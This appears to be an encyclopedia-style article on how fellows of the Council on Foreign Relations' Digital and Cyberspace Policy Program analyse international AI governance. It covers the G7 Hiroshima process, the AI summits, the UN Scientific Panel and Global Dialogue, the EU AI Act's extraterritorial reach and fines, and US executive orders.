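# The Council on Foreign Relations' Digital and Cyberspace Policy Program on International AI Governance

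## The program, its authors and the kinds of rules they study

The Digital and Cyberspace Policy Program is part of the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), a US think tank. Its fellows study how digital technology changes relations between states. They write about cyberattacks on infrastructure, the splitting of the internet into national zones, dealings between governments and technology companies, and the governance of artificial intelligence (AI).

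International AI governance refers to governments' attempts to agree on rules, or at least shared expectations, for how companies build AI and how people use it. The G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, has issued a code of conduct for AI developers. A series of summits that began at Bletchley Park in England in 2023 has produced declarations and pledges. The United Nations has created a scientific panel and a forum for governments, and the European Union and the United States have made domestic rules that affect companies elsewhere. The program's fellows have written about all of these efforts, and one fellow took part in negotiations over the UN bodies before joining CFR.

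### CFR and the program

The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), founded in 1921, is a membership organization and think tank that publishes the magazine *Foreign Affairs*. According to its *Living Our Values*, CFR has more than eighty full-time and adjunct fellows, and its mission is to inform US engagement with the world. That mission explains why much of the program's writing focuses on what Washington should do. CFR's income comes from members' dues, corporate memberships, the magazine, grants, its endowment and rent. It accepts no money from foreign governments and none from companies for research projects. Foundations may fund research, but CFR's rules bar them from influencing the outcome.

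Adam Segal directs the program. He already held the post in 2014, when the conference site Cyber Dialogue listed him as director and as a fellow for China studies at the Council on Foreign Relations. In June 2026, the program's page, *Digital and Cyberspace Policy Program*, named three other experts: Jim Baker, senior fellow for strategic competition; Kat Duffy, senior fellow for digital and cyberspace policy; and Tony Oweke, research fellow for AI.

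In its early years the program focused mainly on the internet. In *Launch of the Cyber Brief Series*, Segal announced a series of short policy memos, the first of which assessed US efforts to spread norms of openness, security and free speech online. He introduced a law professor who specialized in how international law applies to cyberspace in *David Fidler Joins the Digital and Cyberspace Policy Program*, and welcomed another contributor to the program's blog in *Karen Kornbluh Joins Net Politics*. Kornbluh had been US ambassador to the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, and had led work there on the first global principles for internet policymaking. Segal (2016) led *Cyber Week in Review* with a statement of principles on cyber issues that G7 leaders had issued at a summit in Japan. Seven years later the G7, again with Japan as host, began the Hiroshima AI Process.

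### The authors

Segal worked on China before he turned to AI. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Adam Segal* lists his books on Chinese high-technology companies (2003), American innovation and competition from Asia (2011), and conflict between states in cyberspace (2016). Before joining CFR, he was an arms control analyst for the China Project of the Union of Concerned Scientists, where he wrote about missile defense and nuclear weapons. From April 2023 to June 2024, he was a senior adviser in the State Department's cyberspace bureau and led the development of the US government's international strategy for cyberspace and digital policy. He was working for the US government when the G7 began the Hiroshima process and when the first two AI summits met, which is relevant to his assessments of American diplomacy in that period.

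Kat Duffy is a lawyer who works on digital rights and began her international career with the UN refugee agency in Colombia, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' profile *Kat Duffy*. She later worked at the State Department and in nonprofits, where she oversaw more than $100 million in aid and philanthropy for democracy, rights and governance. She also spent five years on the board of the Global Network Initiative, a voluntary arrangement between companies and their critics that helps technology companies protect free expression and privacy when governments press them to hand over user data or remove content. This gave her direct experience of voluntary governance. Her writing on AI focuses on what happens after lawmakers pass a rule and officials must make it work.

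Oweke writes about institutions he helped create. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Tony Oweke* records that he was a digital adviser to Kenya's mission to the United Nations and spoke on AI there for the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of 134 developing countries. He represented the bloc in negotiations to create the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which is to supply governments with evidence, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum open to every UN member state. He then represented it in the talks on how the two bodies would work.

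Oweke discloses his role in the negotiations before the first paragraph of *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. He later reports a dispute over the Panel's independence. Developing countries, whose bloc he had represented, wanted governments to have limited guidance over its administration and more say in nominating experts, while richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. He also criticizes the result, calling the founding resolution vague and blaming political expediency for it. His sympathies show more plainly when he argues for the UN as a venue. In *The World Is Trying to Govern AI. The UN Wants In*, he likens the AI talks to the UN's work toward a convention on international tax cooperation, in which he also represented Kenya. The comparison may be a good one, but he took part in both negotiations, so he knows the bargaining firsthand and has some stake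 in the conclusion.

### Whose view is it?

CFR "takes no institutional positions on matters of policy," so neither CFR nor the program is for or against the EU's AI law, the UN bodies or any other instrument. Both of Oweke's articles end with a notice that the opinions are his alone. The same rule applies to CFR's president, Michael Froman, who published a column on AI governance under his own name in June 2026 (Council on Foreign Relations, 2026). The program has no view of its own, only the views of Segal, Duffy, Oweke and their co-authors, which sometimes overlap. Each argument therefore belongs to the people who signed it, not to CFR. A jointly signed article belongs to all its signers, and in a collection of separately signed pieces each author is responsible only for their own.

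One such collection, *How 2026 Could Decide the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, by McGuire, Duffy and colleagues, was published in January 2026 and shows how widely the fellows can disagree in its six forecasts for the year. Chris McGuire thought the world could be entering an "AI takeoff," a period in which capabilities advance fast enough to transform economies and national security. Michael Horowitz compared AI to electricity and the combustion engine and thought superintelligence was unlikely to appear. Segal called for humility about how much outsiders know about AI development in China.

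Of those six writers only Segal and Duffy belong to the program. The others are CFR colleagues who work on the same questions from elsewhere in the organization:

- Chris McGuire, senior fellow for China and emerging technologies, helped run technology policy at the White House's National Security Council from 2022 to 2024, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Chris McGuire*. His specialty is export controls, and he works within CFR's China Strategy Initiative.
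- Michael Horowitz, senior fellow for technology and innovation, writes on military AI and has explained US executive orders and chip export rules for CFR's readers.
- Vinh Nguyen, senior fellow for AI, is concerned with security, especially with whether organizations can see what their AI systems are doing.
- Jessica Brandt, senior fellow for technology and national security, studies US-China competition.
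- Sebastian Elbaum, who did not take part in the collection, was CFR's first technologist in residence. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Demystifying Artificial Intelligence* (2024) is the record of an evening at which he explained the technology to CFR's guests, with Duffy presiding.

People in the program also work with colleagues outside it. Duffy and Nguyen wrote with Elham Tabassi in July 2026 about how to design a US AI regulator, and Brandt and Segal ran a survey together.

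### The forms the work takes

The program's oldest current outlet is the blog Net Politics. At its launch, the Council on Foreign Relations' *New Blog Net Politics Decodes Internet Governance and Cybersecurity* named Segal as lead author and listed its subjects as cybersecurity, internet governance, digital trade and privacy. The archive of the Council on Foreign Relations' *Net Politics* holds 1,207 items, many of them issues of a weekly news digest, which Duffy compiled through most of 2024 with Kyle Fendorf, a research associate. For example, Duffy and Fendorf (2024), in *Cyber Week in Review*, covered the Seoul AI summit, a Chinese chatbot trained on Xi Jinping's thought, and a congressional bill on AI exports. The digests also reported minor agreements, such as an AI safety pact between Singapore and the United Kingdom in November 2024. They are a useful dated record of events, but the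 fellows give their own judgments in the signed articles.

Those articles range from short commentaries to essays such as Segal's *The AI Balance of Power*, on how AI's effect on geopolitics depends on the path the technology takes. Fellows also speak on podcasts. In *Governance of Artificial Intelligence, With Kat Duffy*, a 2024 episode of The President's Inbox, Duffy discussed whether the US government has the capacity to lead on AI rules. The program's work also includes surveys. For *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, Brandt and Segal collected forecasts for 2035 from foreign policy specialists.

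According to Lawfare's author page *Kat Duffy*, she is also director of LEAD AI, a CFR initiative that brings together company executives, engineers, officials and civil society groups. The MacArthur Foundation, Rockefeller Philanthropy Advisors and the Hewlett Foundation fund it. The Council on Foreign Relations' *LEAD AI* gives its premise as "AI deployment is foreign policy." On this view, the systems that governments and companies build and buy now will affect democracy, security and the balance of power for decades. Participants look for uses of AI that strengthen democratic principles, and they ask how trustworthy use could set American AI apart from what other countries offer. These aims have political content. CFR's rule on institutional positions keeps it from endorsing a particular bill or treaty, but does not make all its projects neutral about democracy or American influence.

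### The 2022 task force and its coalition

Segal's fullest statement on international rules before the AI summits is the Council on Foreign Relations' *Confronting Reality in Cyberspace* (2022). He directed the task force behind it and wrote the text; Nathaniel Fick and Jami Miscik chaired. CFR sponsors such task forces but leaves them solely responsible for what they publish, and members endorse the general thrust without accepting every finding. The task force declared that "the era of the global internet is over" and that Washington could not reverse the internet's fragmentation. It recommended a coalition of willing states, held together by digital trade. It thought a coalition of democracies, which many people had proposed, was too narrow, and noted that most signers of a 2022 declaration on the future of the internet were European, while Brazil, India, Indonesia and South Africa had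 stayed out. A trade bloc of the United States, Japan, South Korea and Europe might offer enough to draw in Brazil and India. Members would keep their own privacy laws within shared principles, let data flow between them, refrain from malicious cyber activity and accept binding settlement of disputes. The task force suggested starting with an existing digital agreement among Chile, New Zealand and Singapore.

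### Three ways to sort the rules

The 2022 coalition combined features that AI initiatives usually keep apart. One is legal force. A court or regulator can act against whoever breaks a binding rule, while a voluntary commitment relies on reputation and peer pressure. The EU AI Act is binding and carries fines. The G7's Hiroshima code is voluntary, although leading AI companies agreed to report on it (Shamir and Khullar, 2025, *The G7 Summit Missed an Opportunity for Progress on Global AI Governance*).

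Binding rules do not always last, however. An executive order is a US president's directive to federal agencies, and a later president can revoke it. The task force raised this worry about a 2022 deal on data transfers between the EU and the United States, because the American side was to rest on such an order. Voluntary norms, meanwhile, have some value. The task force found them "more useful in binding friends together than in constraining adversaries." According to an additional view that the Council on Foreign Relations published with the report, such norms grow slowly and out of self-interest, as when states needed two to three decades after the bombing of Hiroshima to develop agreements on nuclear weapons.

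Initiatives also differ in who may take part. A small club can choose members who already agree, but countries outside it did not help write the rules and may see no reason to follow them. Oweke calls the present arrangements "exclusive multilateral clubs" and regards the United Nations as the only platform where every country can help shape the rules. Including every country also makes agreement harder. By his own account, governments could not agree on detailed principles for the Scientific Panel, so they left its experts to write their own procedures. The General Assembly, in which all member states vote, created the Panel and the Global Dialogue in August 2025, but neither body can impose duties on an AI developer. AEI's *Towards Consensus on AI Science and Governance* (2025) traces both to the Global Digital Compact, a 2024 UN agreement.

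Finally, rules can cross borders without an international agreement. A government can apply its law to foreign companies that do business on its territory, which lawyers call extraterritorial reach. Companies or other governments may also copy a law that does not bind them, which is known as the Brussels effect when the law is European. The task force's example was the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU privacy law that took effect in 2018. Australia, Brazil, Japan and South Korea modeled their own privacy laws on it, and several US states borrowed its terms and procedures.

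None of the main AI initiatives is both binding and universal:

| Initiative | Legal force | Who takes part | Agreement or domestic law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima AI Process | Voluntary | Small club, the G7 | International agreement |
| AI summits | Voluntary | Governments and companies that the host invites | International declarations and pledges |
| Global Dialogue on AI Governance | None; a forum for discussion | All UN member states | UN body |
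| Scientific Panel | None; supplies evidence | Forty experts, serving all UN member states | UN body |
| EU AI Act | Binding | EU institutions and member states | EU law with extraterritorial reach |
| US executive orders | Binding on federal agencies until a president revokes them | One government | National directive with effects abroad |

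## The G7 process, the AI summits and the United Nations

The G7, the AI summits and the United Nations cannot bind AI developers, so each relies on voluntary action. Governments agree on a text, and companies or other governments then choose whether to act on it.

### The Hiroshima AI Process

G7 leaders began this process at their Hiroshima summit in May 2023 to seek a common approach to generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images and other content. On October 30, they welcomed guiding principles and a code of conduct for organizations that develop advanced AI systems. The code contains eleven voluntary actions, according to *Hiroshima AI Process*, a timeline by the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), an advocacy group. These include identifying risks, watching for weaknesses after release, reporting publicly and helping people trace AI-generated content to its source.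 Others concern security, safety research, technical standards and safeguards on the data that go into a model.

Outsiders could not tell who was following the code, so G7 ministers asked the OECD in March 2024 to develop ways of monitoring it. Twenty organizations from ten countries tested a reporting framework that summer, and the OECD opened it to everyone in February 2025. Seventeen organizations published the first reports in April. They included Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, seven Japanese companies and a preparatory school. By May 2026 the total had reached twenty-five, and the OECD was piloting a streamlined version.

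Japan has also recruited governments through the Friends Group, launched in May 2024. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan's *AI Diplomacy* describes the group as a voluntary framework for countries and regions that endorse the spirit of the process. The group had sixty-six members by March 2026. A parallel Partners' Community includes companies, international organizations and advocacy groups, among them CAIDP.

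The framework has no legal means of enforcement after a company files its report. *News & Updates*, from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, describes it as a mechanism for checking how developers apply the code, but it covers only developers that have volunteered. A company that reports weak safeguards risks only its reputation, and one that never reports breaks no law. Governments in the Friends Group are not required to make their companies take part, which helps explain why the group has sixty-six members but the framework has produced twenty-five reports. CAIDP welcomed the reports but urged G7 leaders in 2025 to turn the principles into enforceable law.

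G7 leaders have instead given the Hiroshima process less prominence. After the 2025 summit in Canada, Shamir and Khullar wrote that leaders had turned from safety to growth and adoption. They suggested that the G7 build a coordinated disclosure process on the existing code. The leaders' plan for AI adoption still relied on the Hiroshima process to foster trust. But Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) noted in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, a Brookings Institution briefing, that the leaders' texts from the June 2026 summit at Évian, France, did not mention the process. Officials had updated its reporting framework only a month before the summit.

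CFR's program paid little attention to the Hiroshima process when it began. The G7 issued the code on the same Monday that President Biden signed an executive order on AI. Duffy's digest that week covered the order and the Bletchley summit but not the code, and her next issue did not mention it either. The headlines of the December 8 issue also left out the process, although G7 leaders had endorsed the complete framework that week. Oweke's 2026 articles on the UN do not name the process, though the G7 fits his description of an exclusive club. The Friends Group makes the process less exclusive, but its members from outside the G7 joined after the G7 had written the code.

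### The AI summits

The United Kingdom invited a wider group to Bletchley Park in November 2023. Duffy reported that US Vice President Kamala Harris, European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen and a Chinese vice minister attended. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak hoped Britain could mediate between Washington, Brussels and Beijing, although his deputy said that China should not attend every session. Critics objected that the meeting focused too narrowly on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, and left out independent researchers.

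In 2026, Oweke credited the Bletchley Declaration with giving governments a shared vocabulary for the risks of frontier AI and making safety a matter for joint action. He also credited it with prompting the AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, to publish an evaluation of their capabilities and risks.

Oweke saw a commitment to link AI safety institutes in a network spanning ten countries and the EU as the high point of the Seoul summit in May 2024. Duffy and Fendorf reported that Google, Meta, OpenAI and other companies agreed there to shut down their most advanced models if they could not control certain extreme risks, but did not specify the risks. Without a definition, nobody outside a company can tell when the pledge applies. They also noted that far fewer civil society groups attended than at Bletchley, and that most nongovernmental participants came from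 large AI developers.

According to Oweke, the AI summits turned from safety toward investment and adoption in Paris in February 2025, with funding pledges and business deals. CSIS's *The AI Seoul Summit* credits the earlier Seoul meeting with adding "innovation" and "inclusivity" to the agenda. India sought to put voices from the Global South at the center of its February 2026 summit. Oweke writes that early signs suggest the 2027 summit in Switzerland will return to safety and security.

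He concludes that the summits mobilized political attention and resources but struggled to turn commitments into "coordinated, durable governance outcomes." His account of the changing agenda suggests that this is partly because each host can choose a new theme, so work begun at one summit may not continue at the next.

The safety institutes are the best evidence against Oweke's verdict. Britain and the United States have both dropped "safety" from the names of their institutes, but the American one still tests models. Tanner and colleagues report that in May 2026 it announced agreements to evaluate models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, adding to its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. That work has lasted, but it depends on agreements between individual companies and one government. Oweke's complaint about weak coordination is therefore more persuasive than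 his complaint about durability.

### How the UN process works

UN Secretary-General António Guterres appointed a High-Level Advisory Body on AI in October 2023, and the program covered the body's work in its digests. According to Duffy's summary of the interim report, the advisers thought the UN was well placed to build agreement on principles such as fairness and accountability, but would probably struggle to set out a specific model of governance. Inspired by the vaccine alliance Gavi, they also suggested a shared repository of AI models that countries could adapt to local needs. Their final report, which Duffy and Fendorf covered in September 2024, recommended a scientific panel, a policy forum, an exchange for technical standards and a global fund.

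World leaders adopted the Global Digital Compact a few days later, and with it the commitment to create the Panel and the Dialogue. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025) turned that commitment into a procedure. The Panel's forty members serve three-year terms and write one report a year that must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive." The Dialogue meets for up to two days a year. Oweke's argument for the UN rests on what follows from those meetings:

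1. The two co-chairs of each Dialogue write a summary. Governments do not negotiate its text.
2. The co-chairs of the second Dialogue, in New York in 2027, consult governments to agree on "common understandings" about priority areas for AI governance, drawing on the summaries.
3. Those understandings feed into a high-level review of the Global Digital Compact.
4. During the review, the General Assembly may decide whether the Panel and the Dialogue continue.

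Oweke thinks governments could renew both bodies, add a negotiated outcome to the Dialogue or open talks on an international legal instrument. They could also judge the institutions ineffective and end the UN's work on AI governance. He regards this path to a decision as the UN's clear advantage over the summits.

The path exists, but it does not require governments to agree on anything important. The co-chairs must consult, and the Assembly "may" decide on the bodies' future, but its resolution does not mention a treaty. Both bodies are limited to civilian uses of AI, so governments would need another forum or a new mandate to address warfare, which Oweke includes among the subjects on which the UN could broker agreements.

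Oweke correctly expects the review to take place between October 2027 and August 2028. The General Assembly placed it in its eighty-second session, which opens in September 2027, and the United Nations' *Follow-up and review action 13* reserves the preceding year for consultations on how to organize it. Tanner and colleagues write instead that the review will coincide with the second Dialogue in May 2027. On Oweke's dates, governments would have between five and fifteen months after the May meeting in New York to turn two summaries into shared priorities.

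### Oweke's case for the UN

Many countries wanted AI on the UN's agenda because they expect to live with technology and rules that others have made. Oweke, who negotiated for developing countries, compares their position with two older disputes, over the right to tax multinational companies and over sovereign debt. Many developing countries consider the OECD's proposed division of taxing rights unfair and are pursuing a UN tax convention instead. Creditors largely drive the international debt system, and indebted countries have set up a borrowers' platform in response. In both disputes, poorer countries are trying to change arrangements already in place. They hope to avoid that kind of dependence by taking AI to the UN early.

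The comparisons explain why these governments want a universal forum, but not why it would succeed. The tax convention and the borrowers' platform are also recent, and their results are uncertain. Bargaining over AI is different because governments can give one another taxing rights, but most of the leading AI systems belong to companies concentrated in very few places. The UN Panel's first report put the US share of computing power among the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers at about 75 percent and China's at about 15 percent, according to Tanner and colleagues. A small country can make its views heard by voting in the General Assembly, but its vote doesn't give it any of that computing power.

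Oweke's other main concern is fragmentation. More than eighty countries are working on AI strategies or laws. He expects that, without a credible body to coordinate them, governments will compete to spread their own rules abroad, because a country gains strategic and economic advantages when others adopt its rules. He counts India, Brazil and Indonesia among the contenders, along with the United States, China and the EU.

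In *Who Is Accountable When AI Goes Global?*, Oweke shows how far national approaches already differ. Singapore relies on voluntary frameworks, testing tools and sector-specific rules. India has nonbinding guidelines built on existing laws, while Brazil's legislature is considering a bill that sorts AI uses by risk. A company working in all three must meet different requirements in each. When its system harms someone across a border, the governments involved may have no shared rule for deciding who is responsible. He thinks the UN could at least coordinate agreements in fields such as health, food security and climate, and at most help spread enforceable law.

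He writes that existing efforts suffer from limited scope, exclusivity or a lack of enforcement. The Dialogue is not exclusive, but its scope is limited because it excludes military AI, and it cannot enforce anything.

### What happened in Geneva

The first Dialogue took place in Geneva on July 6 and 7, 2026. Tanner and colleagues describe it as the first international AI forum to bring together all 193 member states. All of them could attend, but CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* counts delegations from 163 countries among more than 3,000 participants, including over sixty ministers. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*, from the EU's diplomatic service, gives higher figures of more than 170 countries and over 4,200 participants. Either count supports Oweke's claim that the UN can assemble countries that smaller clubs leave out.

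Participants had different priorities. The organizers had received more than 1,500 written submissions during six months of consultations. Only governments gave top priority to capacity-building, which means help with skills, computing power and institutions. Most other groups put safety first. The South Centre's *First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), a statement from an organization of developing countries, asked for financing and measurable progress. The process offers little of either. The General Assembly told the UN to support the two bodies within existing resources and invited voluntary donations. If poorer countries want investment more than a say in AI governance, the process's legitimacy may not be enough to keep them interested for long.

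The Panel delivered its report without policy recommendations because its co-chairs, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, feared that recommendations would politicize the evidence. The co-chairs of the Dialogue, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, later published their summary, which completed the first step in Oweke's sequence. According to CADE, the summary records support for closing AI divides, protecting human rights and children, and cooperating across borders. Governments could agree on these broad aims without changing any policy.

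Experts at a private Brookings meeting later that month were mildly encouraged. Several saw Geneva as the first real chance for governments of the Global South to influence AI governance, while others found the discussion abstract. They also pointed out that the Dialogue had a mandate for only one more session. The resolution calls for annual meetings but sets venues only for 2026 and 2027, so the review will probably determine what happens after that. Geneva showed that the UN could gather governments and publish a summary in time for the next step, but the harder work of agreeing on priorities has not yet begun.

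### American resistance and other objections

The United States opposed new UN bodies before Donald Trump returned to office. Lynch (2024) reported in *Biden administration douses UN's AI governance aspirations* that American diplomats had circulated a confidential paper to other governments that called proposals for new panels, funds or mechanisms "premature." The diplomats doubted that a scientific panel could reach consensus on technical questions and preferred to strengthen existing agencies, such as the Food and Agriculture Organization for AI in farming. China, by contrast, wanted the UN to be the main channel for AI governance. The Biden administration still worked through the UN, and in March 2024 it led the negotiation of the General Assembly's first resolution on safe and trustworthy AI, which more than 120 countries sponsored.

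American opposition has taken other forms under Trump. In April 2025 the United States cast the only vote against a draft resolution endorsing a UN commission's role in following up the Compact, while thirty-three countries voted for it, as Digital Watch reported in *TikTok nears US takeover deal as Washington secures control*. The United States still let the General Assembly create the Panel and the Dialogue without a vote that August. In Geneva a White House adviser spoke for the United States and emphasized adoption and economic growth. Neither administration stopped the UN from creating the two bodies, but without senior American involvement the UN has little influence over the government with jurisdiction over most leading developers.

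The competition that Oweke feared is under way. In late June the United States and thirty-four other countries signed a joint statement on AI at a Washington summit on technology supply chains. In July twenty-nine countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish China's World AI Cooperation Organization. Oweke described rivalry between governance models as the likely result of a UN failure, but Washington and Beijing organized their groups while the UN process was just starting. Some participants in the Brookings discussion saw more convergence on risks, with major reports identifying similar dangers to jobs, biosecurity and individual autonomy. Governments may be moving toward agreement on the problems while building separate institutions to deal with them.

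Some critics object to the UN itself. Fiona Alexander, a former US Commerce Department official, wrote for CEPA, a think tank focused on transatlantic relations, that UN headquarters was "unfit to lead digital policy discussions." She complained that the Advisory Body ignored the results of consultations, and she criticized the "silence procedure," under which a draft passes unless a government objects. More than ten states objected to drafts of the Compact, according to the Friedrich Naumann Foundation. Alexander also feared that authoritarian governments would use the UN to extend state control over technology.

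More than 1,000 organizations outside government took part in the first Dialogue, which addresses part of her complaint. But the consultations meant to produce "common understandings" will be between governments, and others will only contribute views. Companies and civil society groups will therefore have less influence at the stage where the text matters most.

Nabil argues in *Global AI Governance and the United Nations* that a single global agency could not handle AI's very different effects across policy areas, so the UN should update its existing institutions. This objection applies more to a large new agency than to two small advisory bodies. It would be stronger if governments used the review to expand the bodies' powers. It is also compatible with Oweke's minimum goal of coordination.

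The UN's slowness is a more serious difficulty. The Stimson Center's *AI on the Agenda* argues that many UN procedures date from "an era of telegrams." The Panel reported that the length of software tasks AI agents can handle doubles every four to seven months. At that rate, that length would double at least twice between the Geneva meeting and the earliest date for the review.

### An illustration: cancer detection across borders

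Oweke writes that cancer-detection systems trained on data from high-income countries continue to misdiagnose patients in the Global South, whose darker skin tones and different disease profiles were missing from the data. He does not work through how each international route would respond, so the following example is an illustration. Suppose a company in a rich country sells a skin-cancer system to a hospital in a poorer one. The system was trained mainly on pictures of light skin, and it misses tumors in some of the hospital's patients.

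Under the Hiroshima code, the developer should identify such risks, monitor the system after release and report publicly. The hospital might learn of the risks from a candid report before it bought the product. However, the code is for developers of advanced AI, especially the large models behind generative AI, and may not cover a specialized image tool. Even a developer that had signed up would not have to withdraw the system or compensate anyone.

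The summits' safety institutes concentrate on frontier models, so they would probably not test this model. A summit like Paris's could raise money to collect and label images from the missing patients, which would address the cause of the errors. A summit like New Delhi's could help the hospital's government press for such a project. Patients would benefit only if donors kept their promises and developers used the new data.

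At the UN, the Scientific Panel could summarize existing studies of these errors in a thematic brief, though its mandate does not cover running clinical trials. The hospital's government could raise the problem at the New York Dialogue and argue for making health a priority area. If other governments agreed, the review could lead to shared testing standards or even treaty talks, but not before late 2027. Until then, the patients depend on their own country's regulators, who could require the seller to prove that the system works on local patients before any hospital uses it.

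## EU and US rules that reach other countries

The European Union and the United States can change how companies build and sell AI abroad without asking other governments to agree. The EU sets conditions for entry to a large market, and the United States has jurisdiction over most of the leading developers.

Duffy compared the EU and the United States in her February 2024 interview on The President's Inbox. She said the EU's market was so large that its digital laws worked to some degree as global governance, because they changed what companies invested in and reported on. The United States had no federal data privacy law, and private investors had paid for most of the recent progress in AI. In practice, companies were governing the technology themselves. Duffy objected that corporate governance "is designed to manage investor risk" rather than risk to society. For example, a company may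 have no commercial reason to make its model work well in a language with few paying users. She thought government should fill such gaps.

### How the EU AI Act applies abroad

The EU AI Act became law in August 2024, and its duties take effect in stages. Under Article 2, the Act covers anyone who puts an AI system or general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are based. It also covers foreign companies that sell nothing in the EU if people there use what their systems produce. For example, a company in Nairobi might rank job applicants for a bank in Lyon. Even if the company has no European office and runs its software in Kenya, the Act applies because the bank uses the rankings in France. The law firm Freshfields notes that the Act also creates the role of authorised representative, someone in the EU who deals with regulators on a foreign provider's behalf.

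Like the UN's two AI bodies, the Act leaves out military uses. It also exempts systems built solely for scientific research. For everything else, a company's duties depend on how much harm the use could do:

- The Act bans some practices outright, such as manipulating people in harmful ways.
- High-risk uses include hiring, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, as well as AI inside products such as medical devices. Providers must manage risks, check the quality of their data, keep technical records and make human oversight possible.
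- Chatbots and deepfakes carry duties of disclosure, so that people know they are dealing with a machine or looking at artificial content.
- Most other uses carry few obligations or none.

General-purpose models, which can serve many of these uses, have separate rules. The Nairobi company's ranking system is high-risk because it affects who gets a job.

### The fines and the postponement

In the January 2026 collection by McGuire and colleagues, Duffy predicted that widespread AI use would face serious enforcement for the first time that year. She wrote that the EU AI Act's high-risk requirements would take full effect in August, with penalties of up to €35 million or 7 percent of global turnover. The date was later changed, and the penalties she cited do not apply to those requirements.

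August was the legal deadline when she wrote, but the European Commission had already proposed amendments in November 2025, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The Commission said consultations that year had revealed problems in putting the Act into practice. The amendments took effect on July 27, 2026, six days before the deadline. Duties for systems used in fields such as employment and education now begin on December 2, 2027, according to the law firm Garrigues, so the Nairobi company has sixteen more months to comply. Duties for AI built into regulated products begin on August 2, 2028.

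The EU AI Act reserves its highest fines for prohibited practices. Breaches of the high-risk duties carry a lower ceiling, as a guide by Agent Liability EU, a compliance website, sets out. In each case the limit for a large company is the fixed sum or the percentage of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with €2 billion in turnover, the percentage is always higher:

| Breach | Ceiling | Maximum for a company with €2 billion in turnover |
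|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practices | €35 million or 7 percent | €140 million |
| Most other duties, including those for high-risk systems | €15 million or 3 percent | €60 million |
| Incorrect or misleading information given to authorities | €7.5 million or 1 percent | €20 million |

Duffy's figure would therefore overstate this company's maximum fine for a faulty hiring system by €80 million. The lower maximum of €60 million could still be a serious threat. If the company earned only €100 million of its turnover in Europe, the fine would exceed half of its annual European sales. The company would have a strong reason to comply, though it could also leave the European market.

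Besides delaying the Act, the amendments banned AI systems that generate nonconsensual sexual images or child sexual abuse material. These bans take effect on December 2, 2026, and carry the highest fines. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the amendments also gave the Commission's AI Office a larger role in enforcement. Providers of general-purpose models are subject to separate rules, and the law firm CMS writes that the Commission could fine them only once the relevant rules had applied for a year. National Law Review warned companies against treating the changes as a broad pause.

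Duffy's wider prediction, that technology policy would be "devilishly difficult" to implement, has held up better than the date she gave. The EU postponed its most demanding rules because they were difficult to apply.

### How far Europe's market power extends

A European law changes products elsewhere when selling one version everywhere costs less than making a separate one for Europe. Training a frontier model is expensive, so a developer that changes its training or testing to satisfy the EU will probably sell the changed model worldwide. Companies can more easily limit human review and disclosure notices to Europe. The Nairobi company could have a person check the rankings for applicants in Lyon but give applicants in Lagos only the automated result.

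An example from Duffy's interview shows that EU rules can change what people in other countries see online without changing the business behind it. The host, James Lindsay, mentioned the prompts that ask internet users to accept cookies, which exist because of EU privacy law. Later, he and Duffy discussed how companies still collect and trade Americans' data.

Governments have only partly copied the EU's approach to AI. Of the three countries whose rules Oweke compared, only Brazil is considering a risk-based law like the EU's. The postponement of the EU's high-risk rules gives other legislatures a reason to wait, since they cannot yet see whether the rules work.

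In January 2026, however, Duffy suggested that governments could use permissive AI rules to attract investment in AI agents, which are systems that act with little supervision. She compared such rules to offshore financial centers. A company that builds its agents in a permissive country must still follow the AI Act to sell them in Europe, but it can develop them and sell them elsewhere under looser rules. Her market argument is therefore convincing for products sold in Europe and for models that are costly to split into versions, but it gives much less reason to expect the same protections everywhere.

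### US executive action

President Biden's October 2023 executive order required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. It also directed the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring US cloud companies to report foreign customers that trained certain large models. Duffy described the order as an attempt to put guardrails around AI while Congress was not regulating it.

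She warned in the same interview that the Supreme Court could weaken the executive branch further. Under the Chevron doctrine, courts deferred to a federal agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. Without that deference, Duffy said, lower courts might have to settle every question about a future AI law, and their decisions would be slow and inconsistent. The Court overruled the doctrine in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* in June 2024. Judges now decide for themselves what a statute means, although Congress can still expressly give an agency discretion. Congress has not passed a comprehensive AI law, so Duffy's prediction about AI remains untested. If it does pass one, it will have to spell out regulators' powers more carefully than it would have under Chevron.

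Biden's order did not last long enough for this to matter much. Donald Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, he ordered officials to end the Biden administration's measures for regulating advanced models.

Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 sought influence abroad by proposing to help American companies sell complete packages of chips, software and services to other countries. In Brandt, Duffy and Doshi's *The Opportunities and Risks of Trump’s AI Action Plan*, Duffy thought the packages would help American companies compete with subsidized Chinese products, but she criticized the plan for treating even longstanding allies as "mere markets to be captured." She noted that India and the EU wanted to depend less on foreign technology, and that the State Department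 had just dismissed many of its technology experts. Brandt objected that the plan called for testing models for national security risks without settling what would happen when a model failed.

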